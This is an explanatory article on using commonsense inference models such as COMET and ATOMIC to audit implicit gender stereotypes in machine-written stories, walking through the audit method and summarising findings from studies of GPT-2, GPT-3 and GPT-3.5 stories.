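# Commonsense inference models such as COMET as audit tools for stereotypes in generated text

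## What does a commonsense inference model do?

A commonsense inference model is a language model that takes a short description of an event and generates inferences about why the people involved acted, what they are like, and how they and others feel. The main example is COMET (short for "commonsense transformers"), which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and Microsoft Research published in 2019 as a way to extend databases of everyday knowledge. Others have since used it to write sarcastic comments, support therapy chatbots and plot stories. Auditors also run it over many machine-written stories and compare its inferences about the female and male characters. This can expose differences in portrayal that aren't explicit in any single sentence.

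From the sentence "X gives Y gifts", a reader can infer that X probably meant to be thoughtful, must have bought the presents first, and comes across as generous, and that Y probably feels appreciated. *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) uses this sentence to illustrate nine kinds of inference. Each kind corresponds to a named relation and answers a fixed question about the event. Relations whose names start with "x" concern the person who acts, and those whose names start with "o" concern other people. The questions below are paraphrased from *Positive AI with Social Commonsense Models* (Sap, 2021).

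| Relation | Question | Inference from "X gives Y gifts" |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why does X do it? | to be thoughtful |
| xNeed | What must X do beforehand? | buy the presents |
| xAttr | How do others see X? | generous, giving |
| xReact | How does X feel afterwards? | good about oneself |
| xWant | What does X want to do next? | to hug Y |
| xEffect | What happens to X? | gets hugged |
| oReact | How do others feel? | appreciated |
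| oWant | What do others want to do next? | open the gift |
| oEffect | What happens to others? | Y blushes |

### ATOMIC, the collection behind the model

The nine relations come from a collection of if-then statements about everyday events, which Sap, Le Bras and colleagues presented in *ATOMIC* (2018). They began with 24,313 events, which are short verb phrases that recur in stories, books, Google Ngrams and Wiktionary idioms. They replaced each mention of a person with a variable, as in "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", and left a blank where a verb seldom occurred with a particular object, as in "drinks ___ in the morning". The variables have to show which mentions refer to the same person, because "PersonX breaks PersonX's arm" and "PersonX breaks PersonY's arm" imply very different things. For events with several people, three workers judged this, and Sap and colleagues kept the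 readings that at least two of them accepted.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then wrote the inferences in their own words. For each event and relation, up to three workers gave up to four answers each. Some events affect only PersonX, so for relations about other people, the workers first said whether the question applied. This produced 877,108 triples, each made of an event, a relation and an inferred phrase.

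Sap and colleagues asked people instead of mining existing text because writers leave out what everyone knows. This makes how often something appears in text a poor guide to how often it happens, a distortion researchers call reporting bias. The drawback for an auditor is that ATOMIC records what paid workers thought likely, so it could include any stereotypes they held. For example, its description of someone who calls the police as "lawful" and "responsible" rests only on a worker's impression.

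To check the answers, Sap and colleagues showed those for 100 events to other workers, who judged 86.2% of them valid. The share was 95.2% for xReact (how PersonX feels) but only 78.4% for xAttr (how others see PersonX), the lowest of the nine relations. The xAttr answers are the most useful for a stereotype audit because they describe character.

### How COMET learns from it

A list of 24,313 events is little help with a new story because most of the story's sentences won't match any of them. In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) therefore trained a language model to add to the list. They started with OpenAI's first GPT model, which had already learned from a large body of text to predict the next word. They then fine-tuned it, training it further on about 710,000 ATOMIC triples.

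Each triple becomes one string of tokens (words or pieces of words): first the event *s*, then the relation *r*, then the inferred phrase *o*. Training adjusts the network's weights so as to make the inferred phrase as probable as possible given the event and the relation. In practice it minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=|s|+|r|}^{|s|+|r|+|o|} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

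*x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *x*₍<ₜ₎ stands for all the tokens before it, and |*s*|, |*r*| and |*o*| are the lengths of the three parts. The sum covers only the inferred phrase, so the model isn't trained to predict the event itself.

One training example pairs the event "PersonX goes to the mall" and the relation xIntent with the phrase "to buy clothes". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network at first gives "to" a probability of 0.5, "buy" after it 0.2, and "clothes" after that 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If training raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, the product is 0.1 and the loss falls to about 2.3. Over hundreds of thousands of triples, the network learns what kind of phrase fits each relation, and can then generate one for an event that is not in ATOMIC.

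The earlier training on ordinary text also matters. When Bosselut and colleagues trained the same network from random weights, the share of its inferences that human raters accepted fell from 56.5% to 49.5%. They also trained a second version of COMET on general facts. Its training data mention mangoes once, as something people use for salsa. When this model started from GPT, it still generated that a mango is a fruit, whereas when it started from random weights, it generated that a mango is a spice. An inference may therefore come from a Mechanical Turk worker or from the text on which OpenAI had trained GPT, and the output doesn't show which, so it is hard to trace a biased inference to its source.

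### One phrase or ten

COMET takes an event and a relation and generates a phrase token by token. The simplest method, greedy decoding, picks the most probable token at each step and produces a single phrase. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial phrases at each step, so a beam of ten produces ten candidates. Several candidates can be right at once. For "PersonX bakes bread", an earlier network that Sap and colleagues had trained on ATOMIC generated "go to the store" and "mix ingredients" among the things PersonX needed to do first.

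However, candidates further down the list are usually worse. Bosselut and colleagues took 100 events that were not in the model's training data and asked five workers to judge each generated phrase. The table gives the percentage of phrases that the workers found plausible, for all nine relations together and for four that are relevant to how a character comes across.

| Method | All nine | xAttr | xIntent | xReact | oReact |
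|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 1 phrase | 77.5 | 77.0 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 69.8 |
| Beam search, 2 phrases | 63.3 | 84.0 | 73.8 | 85.8 | 54.2 |
| Beam search, 5 phrases | 57.6 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 45.4 |
| Beam search, 10 phrases | 56.5 | 57.5 | 68.3 | 76.2 | 37.7 |
| Human answers in ATOMIC | 86.2 | 78.4 | 91.4 | 95.2 | 86.1 |

Later work tends to quote the 77.5% at the top left, the "precision at top 1", which is the share of single best phrases that people accept. Part of the drop below it is an artefact. Many events affect nobody else, so the right answer for the "o" relations is often "none", and a beam can contain "none" only once, which makes the other nine candidates wrong. That does not explain the drop for xAttr, where every event has an answer and the rate still falls from 77.0% to 57.5%. An auditor who takes ten candidates per sentence gets more material to average over, but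 should expect people to reject about four in ten of the character descriptions.

The version trained on general facts scored 91.7% on the same kind of rating with greedy decoding. Both percentages are for 2019 models, which are very small by today's standards.

### Which COMET?

The name covers several models, and studies of COMET's accuracy and bias do not all concern the same one. Three of them matter most.

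The version that scored 91.7% was trained on 100,000 statements from ConceptNet, an older collection of general commonsense statements that combines crowdsourced entries with existing databases. One example is "take a nap, Causes, have energy". This version takes a word or phrase as input, whereas the ATOMIC version takes an event involving people. Given "doctor" and the relation CapableOf, the ConceptNet version generates "save life". Some of its lead in the ratings probably reflects easier material, such as the statement that bread is a food. Sap and colleagues matched ATOMIC's relations to the nearest ones in ConceptNet and found at most 7% of the triples in common, and 0% for attributes. A finding about the ConceptNet version is therefore weak evidence about the ATOMIC version, whose nine social relations are the relevant ones for characters in a story.

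The third version dates from 2020, when Hwang and colleagues enlarged ATOMIC to 1.33 million triples and called the result ATOMIC 2020. (*COMET-M*, a later paper, gives 1.1 million, which matches the size of their training set.) They kept the 877,000 original triples, had workers write 34,000 more of the same kind, and added large new sets on the uses of objects and on what might prevent an event (for example, X cannot adopt a cat because X is allergic). They also added 172,000 statements from ConceptNet. For three of the ConceptNet relations, workers removed statements that were invalid or that described people in a prejudiced way. That check provides little evidence about the social relations, because most of the triples there came from ATOMIC.

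Hwang and colleagues also replaced GPT with BART, a language model of about 400 million parameters. Raters accepted 84.5% of the phrases that BART generated after training on ATOMIC 2020. This figure is not directly comparable with the 77.5% from 2019, because raters now chose among four labels and "sometimes/likely" counted as acceptance. BART trained on the old ATOMIC reached 83.1% on that dataset's test events, so the newer data seem to have added breadth more than accuracy. GPT-3, which saw only a few examples and had over 400 times as many parameters, reached 73.0%, but this result is not evidence about current language models.

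The 2020 version has 23 relations, though some sources give 34 or 51. The 23 are the nine social relations in the first table, seven about physical things and seven about how events follow one another. The 34 is the number of relations in ConceptNet, as listed on the 2019 documentation page *Relations* and found in the training data of the ConceptNet version of COMET. (Hwang and colleagues count 36 in the release they used.) The two numbers are easy to mix up because Hwang and colleagues rated ConceptNet alongside their own collection, and their list of question templates for the raters has 34 rows. The 51 most likely comes from software that offers both sets. The toolkit that Ismayilzada and Bosselut describe in *kogito* (2023) has the relations of ATOMIC 2020 and ConceptNet built in, and because the two sets share six names, together they have 51 distinct ones.

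*COMET-M* (2023) mentions three later versions, one for whole paragraphs, one for images and one trained on triples generated by GPT-3, and adds a model for sentences that contain several events. West, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *NovaCOMET*, dropped the fixed relations. Their model accepts any question in plain English, and its training data came from OpenAI's models at a cost of about $400, against an estimated $40,000 for ATOMIC 2020. Free questions let an auditor ask about traits that the nine relations miss, but an auditor who compares two groups has to put the same question to every sentence, which fixed relations guarantee. Training data generated by a language model also carry that model's biases instead of the workers'.

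### Stereotypes, stated and implied

A stereotype is a belief about what members of a social group are like, which people apply to individuals because they belong to the group. In Sap's example, a store owner turns on the security cameras, and a reader infers that the owner is worried and wants to protect the shop. If the owner does it because someone with a headscarf has just walked in, the reader also recognizes an unstated stereotype, that people with headscarves are threatening.

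Huang, Brahman and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*, distinguish explicit from implicit bias. "Women can't park" is explicit because it states the stereotype outright. A story in which a man guides a woman into a parking space, unasked, is implicit because the reader has to infer that she could not manage alone. Similarly, they treat "women are weak" as explicit and "women cry" as implicit.

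For an audit, implicit bias in text is a difference in how groups come across that readers infer from what the characters do. A story about a woman who gets help with parking is evidence of bias only if women need help in story after story and men seldom do. Psychologists also use the term for attitudes that people hold without being aware of them, but text can be biased in the audit's sense whether or not the language model that wrote it has such attitudes.

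Commonsense inference models can help auditors find stereotypes that a story implies but doesn't state. A keyword search will find "women can't park" but miss a scene in which a man steps in to direct a woman who is parking. COMET generates short phrases describing characters' unstated motives, traits and feelings, which a program can then score and compare across thousands of stories.

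## How is generated text audited with such a model?

Huang and colleagues designed an audit that later work has reused. They believed theirs was the first study of implied gender bias in machine-written stories. A language model writes the stories. Software identifies each story's main character and their gender, and COMET generates inferences about the character's traits, feelings and motives. The auditors then score the inferences and compare female characters with male ones.

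A five-sentence story illustrates the steps. Tina works hard to make spaghetti for her boyfriend and is proud of it. He eats the whole plate and tells her it is good. Then she tastes it herself, finds it disgusting, and is touched that he pretended to like it.

### Writing the stories

Huang and colleagues used the medium-sized version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They fine-tuned it on ROCStories, a collection of 98,161 short stories with titles, so that it learned to write a story for a given title. They then gave it titles from outside its training data and collected 9,796 stories, which averaged about 37 tokens. For comparison, they ran the same audit on the human-written stories for those titles.

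*A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) introduced ROCStories, a collection of stories about everyday life written by paid Mechanical Turk workers. Each story had five sentences of at most 70 characters each, with a clear beginning and ending and nothing irrelevant in between. The stories also had to be realistic, so the instructions gave a basketball game between a puppy and a kitten as an example of what not to write.

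These rules leave little room for description, so a reader has to infer most of what the characters are like. The stories also suit COMET because they are closer to its training data, ATOMIC, than a novel would be. Some of the events in ATOMIC come from ROCStories. *Event2Mind* (Rashkin, Sap and colleagues, 2018), a similar, earlier collection, took 55% of its events from ROCStories.

Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell where a stereotype came from. GPT-2 learned first from web pages and then from the Mechanical Turk workers' stories, so it could have learned a stereotype from either.

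The sampling settings can also affect how many stereotypes appear. At each step, GPT-2 sampled from the 40 most probable tokens, with a temperature of 0.7. A temperature below 1 favours the more probable tokens. At 0.7, a token that was twice as probable as another becomes about 2.7 times as probable. If the stereotyped continuation is usually the more probable one, this setting produces more stereotypes than a higher temperature would. *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (Lucy and Bamman, 2021) used a temperature of 0.9, so the size of its gender differences is not directly comparable.

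### Finding the protagonist

The next step is coreference resolution, which groups the words in a text that refer to the same person or thing. Huang and colleagues used the SpanBERT model for this. In the spaghetti story, it should put "Tina", "she" and "herself" in one group and "her boyfriend" and "he" in another. The program treats the character with the most mentions as the protagonist. Their illustration lists five mentions of Tina, while the boyfriend appears in only three sentences, so Tina is the protagonist.

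Huang and colleagues audited only protagonists because stories tend to portray them more favourably than antagonists, whatever their gender. If GPT-2 made most of its villains men, comparing all male characters with all female characters would confuse the effect of gender with that of role. The drawback is that the audit considers other characters only for their effect on the protagonist and the protagonist's effect on them. If a language model wrote women mainly as wives and mothers in stories about men, this audit would largely miss it.

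Counting mentions works well for a five-sentence text with two people, but it is riskier for longer texts, such as the stories in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), which average 1,388 words. Coreference models also make mistakes and have their own gender biases, although Huang and colleagues thought these problems might matter less in short stories.

### Assigning a gender

The program labels Tina female because her pronouns are "she" and "her", and it would label her male if they were "he", "him" and "his". The table shows how many stories this rule could classify. The last column assumes one human story for each of the 9,796 titles.

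| | GPT-2 stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Female protagonist | 2,078 | 3,127 |
| Male protagonist | 3,619 | 4,231 |
| Unresolved | 4,099 (42%) | about 2,440 (25%) |

Most of the unresolved stories are in the first person. If Tina had told the story herself, "I made spaghetti for my boyfriend" would contain no gendered pronoun for her, and the audit would drop the story. The dropped stories also differ between GPT-2 and the human writers, so a comparison between the two no longer covers the same titles. The audit also excludes people who use "they", because it has only two genders.

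Other auditors have handled these cases differently:

- Lucy and Bamman labelled a character female or male if at least 75% of the pronouns agreed, which allows for some coreference errors. Of their 734,560 characters, 48.3% had no pronouns at all. For these they used titles such as "Mrs", and then US birth records, if at least 90% of the babies with that name had the same gender.
- Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (a different Huang), applied the COMET method to stories by GPT-3.5 and by Reddit users. They kept first-person stories as a separate group, and put protagonists with mixed or other pronouns in a group called "Other". That group was large, which they attributed partly to coreference errors.
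- *More Women, Same Stereotypes* relied on names alone. Its prompts asked for the main character's full name, so even a first-person story had one.
- *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) avoided the problem by setting a gender in the request, for example by asking for a story for a "son" instead of a "daughter". However, this measures how stories differ by the child they are for, which need not match how they portray female and male characters.

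Huang and colleagues preferred pronouns to names as evidence of gender because they considered pronouns more inclusive. A name only suggests a person's gender, and US birth records are a poor guide to names from elsewhere. In a first-person story, though, a name may be the only clue to the narrator's gender.

### Removing names and pronouns

COMET's relations distinguish the person who acts from everyone else, so the program must also identify the protagonist's role in each sentence. Tina is the subject of the first sentence and her boyfriend is the object, but he is the subject of the third, where he eats the spaghetti.

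The program then replaces every name and pronoun with a neutral placeholder. The first sentence becomes "Protagonist made spaghetti for CharacterA", and the third begins "CharacterA ate the whole plate". Without this step, COMET might generate different inferences for "Tina made spaghetti" and "Tom made spaghetti", and the audit would pick up COMET's own stereotypes about names. After anonymisation, the two sentences are identical, so COMET's inferences are too. Any remaining difference between the groups has to come from what the characters do and how the sentences describe it. A simple classifier trained on the anonymised sentences had little success guessing the protagonist's gender.

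However, anonymisation removes the characters' relationship as well as their gender. "Her boyfriend" becomes "CharacterA", who could be a flatmate or a customer. A reader who finds the story stereotyped probably does so because a woman is cooking for her boyfriend, and that information is no longer in COMET's input. Keeping the word "boyfriend" would preserve the relationship, but it would also strongly suggest that the cook is a woman.

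COMET also receives one sentence at a time. In the fourth sentence, Tina tries "it" and finds "it" disgusting, but nothing in the sentence indicates that "it" is her own cooking. The third sentence describes two events, eating and praising, whereas ATOMIC's event phrases average 4.6 words and usually describe one event.

### Asking COMET five questions

Huang and colleagues used the 2019 version of COMET to collect up to five kinds of inference for each sentence. The examples below are from the spaghetti story.

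| Kind of inference | COMET relations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The protagonist's attributes | xAttr | friendly |
| The protagonist's mental state | xReact | hungry |
| How others feel because of the protagonist | oReact | grateful |
| How the protagonist feels because of others | not stated, probably oReact | happy |
| The protagonist's motivations | xIntent, xWant, xNeed | to feed |

The paper names no relation for the fourth kind, but oReact is the natural choice. When the boyfriend eats the spaghetti, he is the one acting, so Tina is one of the "others" whose feelings oReact describes. The same relation would then give his feelings in the first sentence and hers in the third. Bosselut and colleagues found oReact less reliable than xReact. Accuracy also depends heavily on how many phrases an auditor takes per question, and Huang and colleagues don't report that number.

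The motivation category includes more than motives, because only xIntent describes why someone acted. An xNeed inference such as "buy the presents" describes preparation. If the scoring program counts "buy" as a word about money, a generous character appears to have a financial motive.

ATOMIC also has a relation for how others see the person who acts, but none for how they see the person acted upon. In the earlier example of a man who guides a woman into a parking space, COMET can generate that he is helpful and that she feels grateful. But none of the five questions covers the scene's implication that she can't park. The audit is therefore better at detecting stereotypes about what women and men do than about what others do to them or for them.

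### Scoring the attributes

The next step is to turn thousands of short phrases such as "friendly" into numbers. For attributes, Huang and colleagues measured appearance, intellect and power. They took their method from Lucy and Bamman, who had applied it to the verbs and adjectives in GPT-3's stories.

The method starts from lists of words about appearance, power and intellect. The appearance and power lists come from a crowdsourced lexicon of stereotypes that Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein built for *Shirtless and Dangerous* (2016), a study of 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction. Lucy and Bamman use 201 words for appearance and 98 for intellect, the latter from a related lexicon called Empath. Counting these words would miss related words that aren't on the lists, so the method measures similarity instead.

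To do this, it uses word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers called a vector. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. (They can also absorb stereotypes from the text behind them.) The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The score of an inferred word *x* for a list *L* is its average cosine with the words on the list:

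$$S(x, L) = \frac{\cos(e(x), e(a_1)) + \dots + \cos(e(x), e(a_n))}{n}$$

Here *e*(*x*) is the vector of *x*, and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the *n* words on the list. As an invented example, suppose the appearance list has three words and "friendly" has cosines of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15 with them. Its appearance score is then 0.30.

A high appearance score means that a word relates to appearance, whether or not the word is flattering. "Ugly" is likely to score high, as "beautiful" does. Similarly, "stupid" may score high for intellect, so a higher intellect score doesn't always mean that a character comes across as cleverer.

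For power, the direction matters, and average similarity is a poor guide to it because opposites such as "strong" and "weak" tend to have similar vectors. Lucy and Bamman therefore used an axis that runs from weakness to strength, an approach that An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, had applied to 732 pairs of opposites from ConceptNet. The axis is the average vector of the strength words, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, minus the average vector of the weakness words, *b*₁ to *b*ₘ:

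$$\vec{p} = \frac{e(a_1) + \dots + e(a_n)}{n} - \frac{e(b_1) + \dots + e(b_m)}{m}$$

A word's power score is its cosine similarity with this axis. Positive scores indicate strength, and negative scores indicate weakness.

An example with invented vectors of two numbers each (Huang and colleagues' have 300) shows the difference. Let "strong" be (3, 1) and "dominant" (5, 1), so that their average is (4, 1). Let "weak" be (0, 5) and "submissive" (2, 5), with an average of (1, 5). The axis is then (4, 1) − (1, 5) = (3, −4). If "friendly" is (3, 4), its power score is

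$$\frac{3 \times 3 + 4 \times (-4)}{5 \times 5} = \frac{-7}{25} = -0.28$$

where the two fives are the lengths of the vectors. By the first formula, "friendly" would have an average similarity of 0.78 to the strength words, which looks like a sign of power. But its similarity to the weakness words is 0.88, and the axis takes both into account.

Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz tested both formulas on words that people had rated for valence (how positive a word is), arousal (how excited or active) and dominance (how much in control). They hid some of the ratings, predicted them with each formula and measured the correlation between the predicted and human rankings, where 1 is a perfect match.

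| Formula | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Axis | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The axis did much better on all three, including dominance, which is close to power. This is a reason to trust the audit's power scores more than its scores for appearance and intellect, which still use average similarity because their lists have no opposites. The test doesn't cover the appearance and intellect lists directly, and it doesn't show that the scores capture how a whole story portrays someone.

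### From words to a group gap

Raw scores for appearance and power are on different scales, so Huang and colleagues converted them to z-scores. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a score is above or below the average. If the average power score is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.15 (again invented), the z-score of "friendly" is (−0.28 − 0.02) / 0.15 = −2.0.

They then took the median for each gender. Suppose the female protagonists' attributes have z-scores of −2.0, −0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the male protagonists' have −0.9, −0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The medians are −0.1 and 0.2, so the men score 0.3 standard deviations higher. With means, which Lucy and Bamman used, the gap would be 0.4, because the −2.0 for "friendly" lowers the women's average. A median is less sensitive to a few odd inferences, but it can miss a strong stereotype that appears in only a minority of stories.

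### Scoring feelings and motives

For the three kinds of inference about feelings, Huang and colleagues looked words up in the NRC lexicon, which uses human ratings to score about 20,000 English words from 0 to 1 for valence, arousal and dominance. They used only the valence and arousal scores. "Honest", for example, has a valence of 0.927 and "dissatisfaction" 0.115. They again converted the scores to z-scores and compared medians.

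A lookup is simpler than a similarity score and rests directly on human judgments, but a word outside the lexicon gets no score. This is less of a problem here than with older lists such as ANEW, which has only about 1,000 words according to *Sentiment Analysis* (2020). The lexicon also gives each word a single score for all its meanings. One of COMET's inferences in the spaghetti story is "full", which means something different for a person who has just eaten a plate of pasta than for a car park.

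Motives are usually longer phrases, such as "to feed", and are hard to place on a scale. Huang and colleagues therefore analyzed them with LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories such as family, power or anger. They then ran a regression to see which categories were associated with which gender.

The approach comes from Rashkin and colleagues, who had used a forerunner of COMET on 772 film scripts. They replaced characters with neutral variables, generated the ten most probable intentions and reactions for each event, and added up the LIWC scores for each character. Their regression was logistic, which for a single category has this form:

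$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 w$$

Here *p* is the probability that the character is a woman, *c* is the character's standardised score for the category, and *w* is the number of words written about the character. If β₁ is 0.2 for family, then among characters with the same word count, one whose family score is one standard deviation higher has about 22% higher odds of being a woman. Word count matters because a character with more text gets more inferences, which can raise the score in every category. Huang and colleagues also controlled for word count.

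When an audit tests many categories, a few will seem to differ between women and men by chance. Rashkin and colleagues allowed for this with Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence for each category as the number of tests grows. Huang and colleagues don't mention a correction. This matters little for differences significant at p < 0.001, but those significant only at p < 0.05 are less reliable.

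### Comparing like with like

By these measures, the male protagonists came across as more intellectual and the female ones as more defined by their looks. This gap could arise because GPT-2 portrays women and men differently in similar situations, or because the titles lead it to put them in different situations. People wrote the titles, and a title that contains a woman's name or mentions a football match may determine both the protagonist's gender and the topic.

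Lucy and Bamman controlled for the prompt by generating several stories from each one. GPT-3 sometimes made the same character a woman in one story and a man in another, and they paired these stories to get a set of 7,334. Both stories in a pair start with the same sentence, so that sentence can't explain a difference between them. Huang and colleagues did not pair their stories, so the differences they found between groups may partly reflect the titles.

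## What stereotypes have these audits found?

The audits have mostly found familiar stereotypes. Female characters come across as more defined by their looks, and male characters as more intellectual. Female characters' motives more often concern family, while male characters' motives more often concern power, risk or death. The evidence comes from one study of film scripts and two of machine-written stories, and the newest language model in these studies is GPT-3.5. The differences are small where the published figures are detailed enough to show their size.

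### Film scripts

The first audit of this kind examined text written by people. In 2018, Rashkin and colleagues presented Event2Mind, the forerunner of ATOMIC and COMET. They showed each of 24,716 event phrases to three Mechanical Turk workers, who wrote why PersonX acted, how PersonX felt afterwards and how anyone else felt. They trained a small neural network to generate such answers for new events. Unlike COMET, this network started with only word vectors trained on Google News and learned the rest from the workers' answers.

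The network roughly predicted what a person would write. For events outside its training data, its ten most probable phrases included a worker's answer 40% of the time for both PersonX's motive and PersonX's reaction. These figures understate its quality, because an event can have several reasonable explanations.

Rashkin and colleagues ran the network on scene descriptions from 772 film scripts, which had over 21,000 characters and came from a collection published in 2015. The paper's examples are from *Pretty Woman* (1990) and *Juno* (2007). When Vivian in *Pretty Woman* sits on her bed, lost in thought, the network predicts that she is sad or worried. The table shows the main LIWC categories that differed between female and male characters. The "discrepancy" category covers words such as "should" and "would".

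| Inferences about | Higher for women | Higher for men |
|---|---|---|
| The character's motives | affiliation, friends, family, body, sex, eating and drinking, seeing, insight, discrepancy | death, health, anger, negative emotion, risk, power, achievement, reward, work, cause, tentativeness |
| The character's reactions | positive emotion, affiliation, friends, reward, eating and drinking, sex, body | work, achievement, power, health |
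| Other people's reactions | positive emotion, affiliation, friends, eating and drinking, seeing, insight | achievement, risk, sadness, negative emotion, anger |

Rashkin and colleagues concluded that films portray women as helpful and sociable, often through food, and emphasize their looks and sexuality. Men's actions had more to do with achievement and violence, and other people reacted to men with more sadness and anger. Most of the differences were significant at p < 0.001 after Holm's correction. The weakest results, at p < 0.05, were health in men's own reactions, and risk and anger in other people's reactions to men.

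With 21,000 characters, a correlation of only about 0.03 can be statistically significant, and the paper doesn't report effect sizes, so the effects could be small. The regression controlled only for the number of words about each character. Women appeared in just 29.4% of scenes, and if most villains and most characters in action films are men, role and genre could explain much of the violence.

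Rashkin and colleagues also repeated the analysis using the workers' answers instead of the network's, and found similar kinds of gender bias. They report this in one sentence, without numbers. The result suggests that the pattern didn't originate in the network. However, the network was trained on those same answers, so any stereotypes the workers held would affect both analyses. The workers saw "PersonX" instead of a name, but they may still have pictured a woman when PersonX was cooking.

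### Two audits of machine-written stories

Huang and colleagues (2021) audited the GPT-2 stories described earlier. Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024) applied the same method to 206,226 GPT-3.5 stories averaging about 540 tokens. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and this version of GPT-3.5 from 2023, so neither audit is evidence about current models.

Both audits had human-written stories for comparison. For GPT-3.5, these were 272,600 stories that Reddit users wrote in response to the same roughly 97,000 prompts, such as one in which the moon is a giant egg that has started to hatch.

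In both audits, the language model favoured male protagonists. Among stories whose protagonist's gender the program could identify, 63.5% of GPT-2's and 57.5% of the human-written ones were about men. The program left so many stories unclassified that the true difference may be larger or smaller.

GPT-3.5 usually kept the protagonist's gender when the prompt was about "him" or "her", whereas the Reddit users varied it more. The model's default gender is easier to see from prompts in the first or second person. GPT-3.5 tended to respond to these in the third person, and more often about a man than a woman. The Reddit users mostly responded to them in the first person, but their third-person stories were also more often about men.

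### Looks, intellect and power

In the 2021 audit, male protagonists scored higher for intellect and female protagonists for appearance, in both GPT-2's stories and human-written stories. The appearance gap was larger in GPT-2's stories. Since Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-2 on human stories of the same kind, the model seems to have exaggerated a stereotype already in its training data. But they report the sizes of the gaps and the power scores only in a chart. In the text, they give no significance test for the gaps and don't say which gender scored higher for power.

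The table shows the average for female protagonists minus the average for male ones, calculated from the averages in the 2024 audit. The unit is one standard deviation across all the stories, human and machine-written. A positive number means that the women scored higher.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Intellect | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Power | −0.15 | −0.07 |
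| Dominance | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Valence | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Arousal | −0.13 | −0.08 |

All six gaps go the same way for GPT-3.5 as for the Reddit users, but are larger for GPT-3.5. Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz describe the two sets of biases as similar and don't test whether one is larger. GPT-3.5, like GPT-2, seems to have exaggerated the appearance stereotype, and perhaps the others too. Part of the difference could instead come from the prompts, because GPT-3.5 and the Reddit users did not choose women for the same ones.

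Even the largest gap is small compared with the variation between stories. If someone picked one GPT-3.5 story about a woman and one about a man at random, the woman would have the higher appearance score about 57% of the time, assuming the scores are roughly normally distributed, compared with 50% if there were no gap. A reader would be unlikely to notice this in a handful of stories, which is a reason to audit thousands. The small gap also means that the audit can't show that any particular story is stereotyped.

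Scores depended much more on who wrote the story than on the protagonist's gender. GPT-3.5's male protagonists scored 0.77 higher for power than the Reddit users' male protagonists, about five times the gap between GPT-3.5's men and women. GPT-3.5's women even scored lower for appearance (−0.13) than the Reddit users' men (0.22). An auditor who looked only at women's appearance scores might conclude that GPT-3.5 was less biased than people, although it portrayed women and men more differently than people did.

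Without using COMET, Lucy and Bamman found a similar pattern in stories by GPT-3, a 2020 model. Female characters were more associated with family and appearance than male ones. They also came across as less powerful, even when the prompt described them with a verb that suggested power. Their result makes it less likely that COMET alone produced the gaps. But the three studies of language models used similar word lists and the same kind of word vectors, so a flaw in the scoring could have affected them all.

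### Feelings

The 2021 audit found no overall gender difference in how the protagonists themselves felt. Valence and arousal were about the same for women and men. The differences appeared only when characters affected one another:

- Female protagonists were more likely to make other people feel positive.
- Male protagonists were more aroused by what other people did. "Enraged" is a high-arousal word, but so are words for excitement, so this doesn't show that the men were angrier.

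In their conclusion, Huang and colleagues describe female protagonists as "more positive" when they interact with others. This is a little misleading, because the result they report is about how the other people felt. That result matches the film study, in which other people's reactions to women contained more positive emotion. The two studies' findings differ on the characters' own feelings, since women's own reactions were more positive in the films.

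In the 2024 audit, female protagonists had higher valence and lower arousal. This is compatible with the null result from 2021, because the 2024 audit scored COMET's inferences about the protagonist's attributes, while the 2021 audit scored inferences about feelings. A character with a positive attribute, such as kindness, can still be miserable.

A common stereotype is that women are more emotional than men, and earlier studies found that human-written fiction often portrays them that way. Neither COMET audit found higher arousal for women. Arousal is an imperfect measure of emotionality, though. Sadness has fairly low arousal, so a story full of crying women might not score high.

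### Motives

In the 2021 audit, inferences about female protagonists' motives contained more words about family, the body and sex, and more discrepancy words. Inferences about male protagonists' motives contained more words about leisure, money, power, risk and death. Huang and colleagues interpret the death category as violence, but it would include words about a man wanting to bury his father as well as words about a man wanting to kill someone.

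These results resemble those for films. All four of the women's categories also appear among women's motives in the film study, and power, risk and death again appear among men's. The agreement is notable because the texts were so different, and because the 2021 audit covered only protagonists, so an excess of male villains can't explain its results for risk and death as it might for the films. However, both inference models may have learned the same stereotypes, because Mechanical Turk workers wrote the training answers for both and many of the events came from the same collection of stories.

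Huang and colleagues found that some motives, such as anxiety, death and risk, were linked to gender in GPT-2's stories but not in the human ones. They report that death and risk were more common among men's motives, but don't say in the text which gender had more motives related to anxiety. GPT-2 may have learned these associations before its fine-tuning.

This is limited evidence of exaggeration, because a link can be significant in one set of stories and just miss significance in another even if it is almost equally strong in both. A shortage of human stories doesn't explain the difference, since the protagonist's gender was clear in 7,358 human stories and 5,697 by GPT-2. But Huang and colleagues don't report directly testing whether the links differed in strength, and they show the strengths only as circle sizes in a chart.

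### How much evidence is there?

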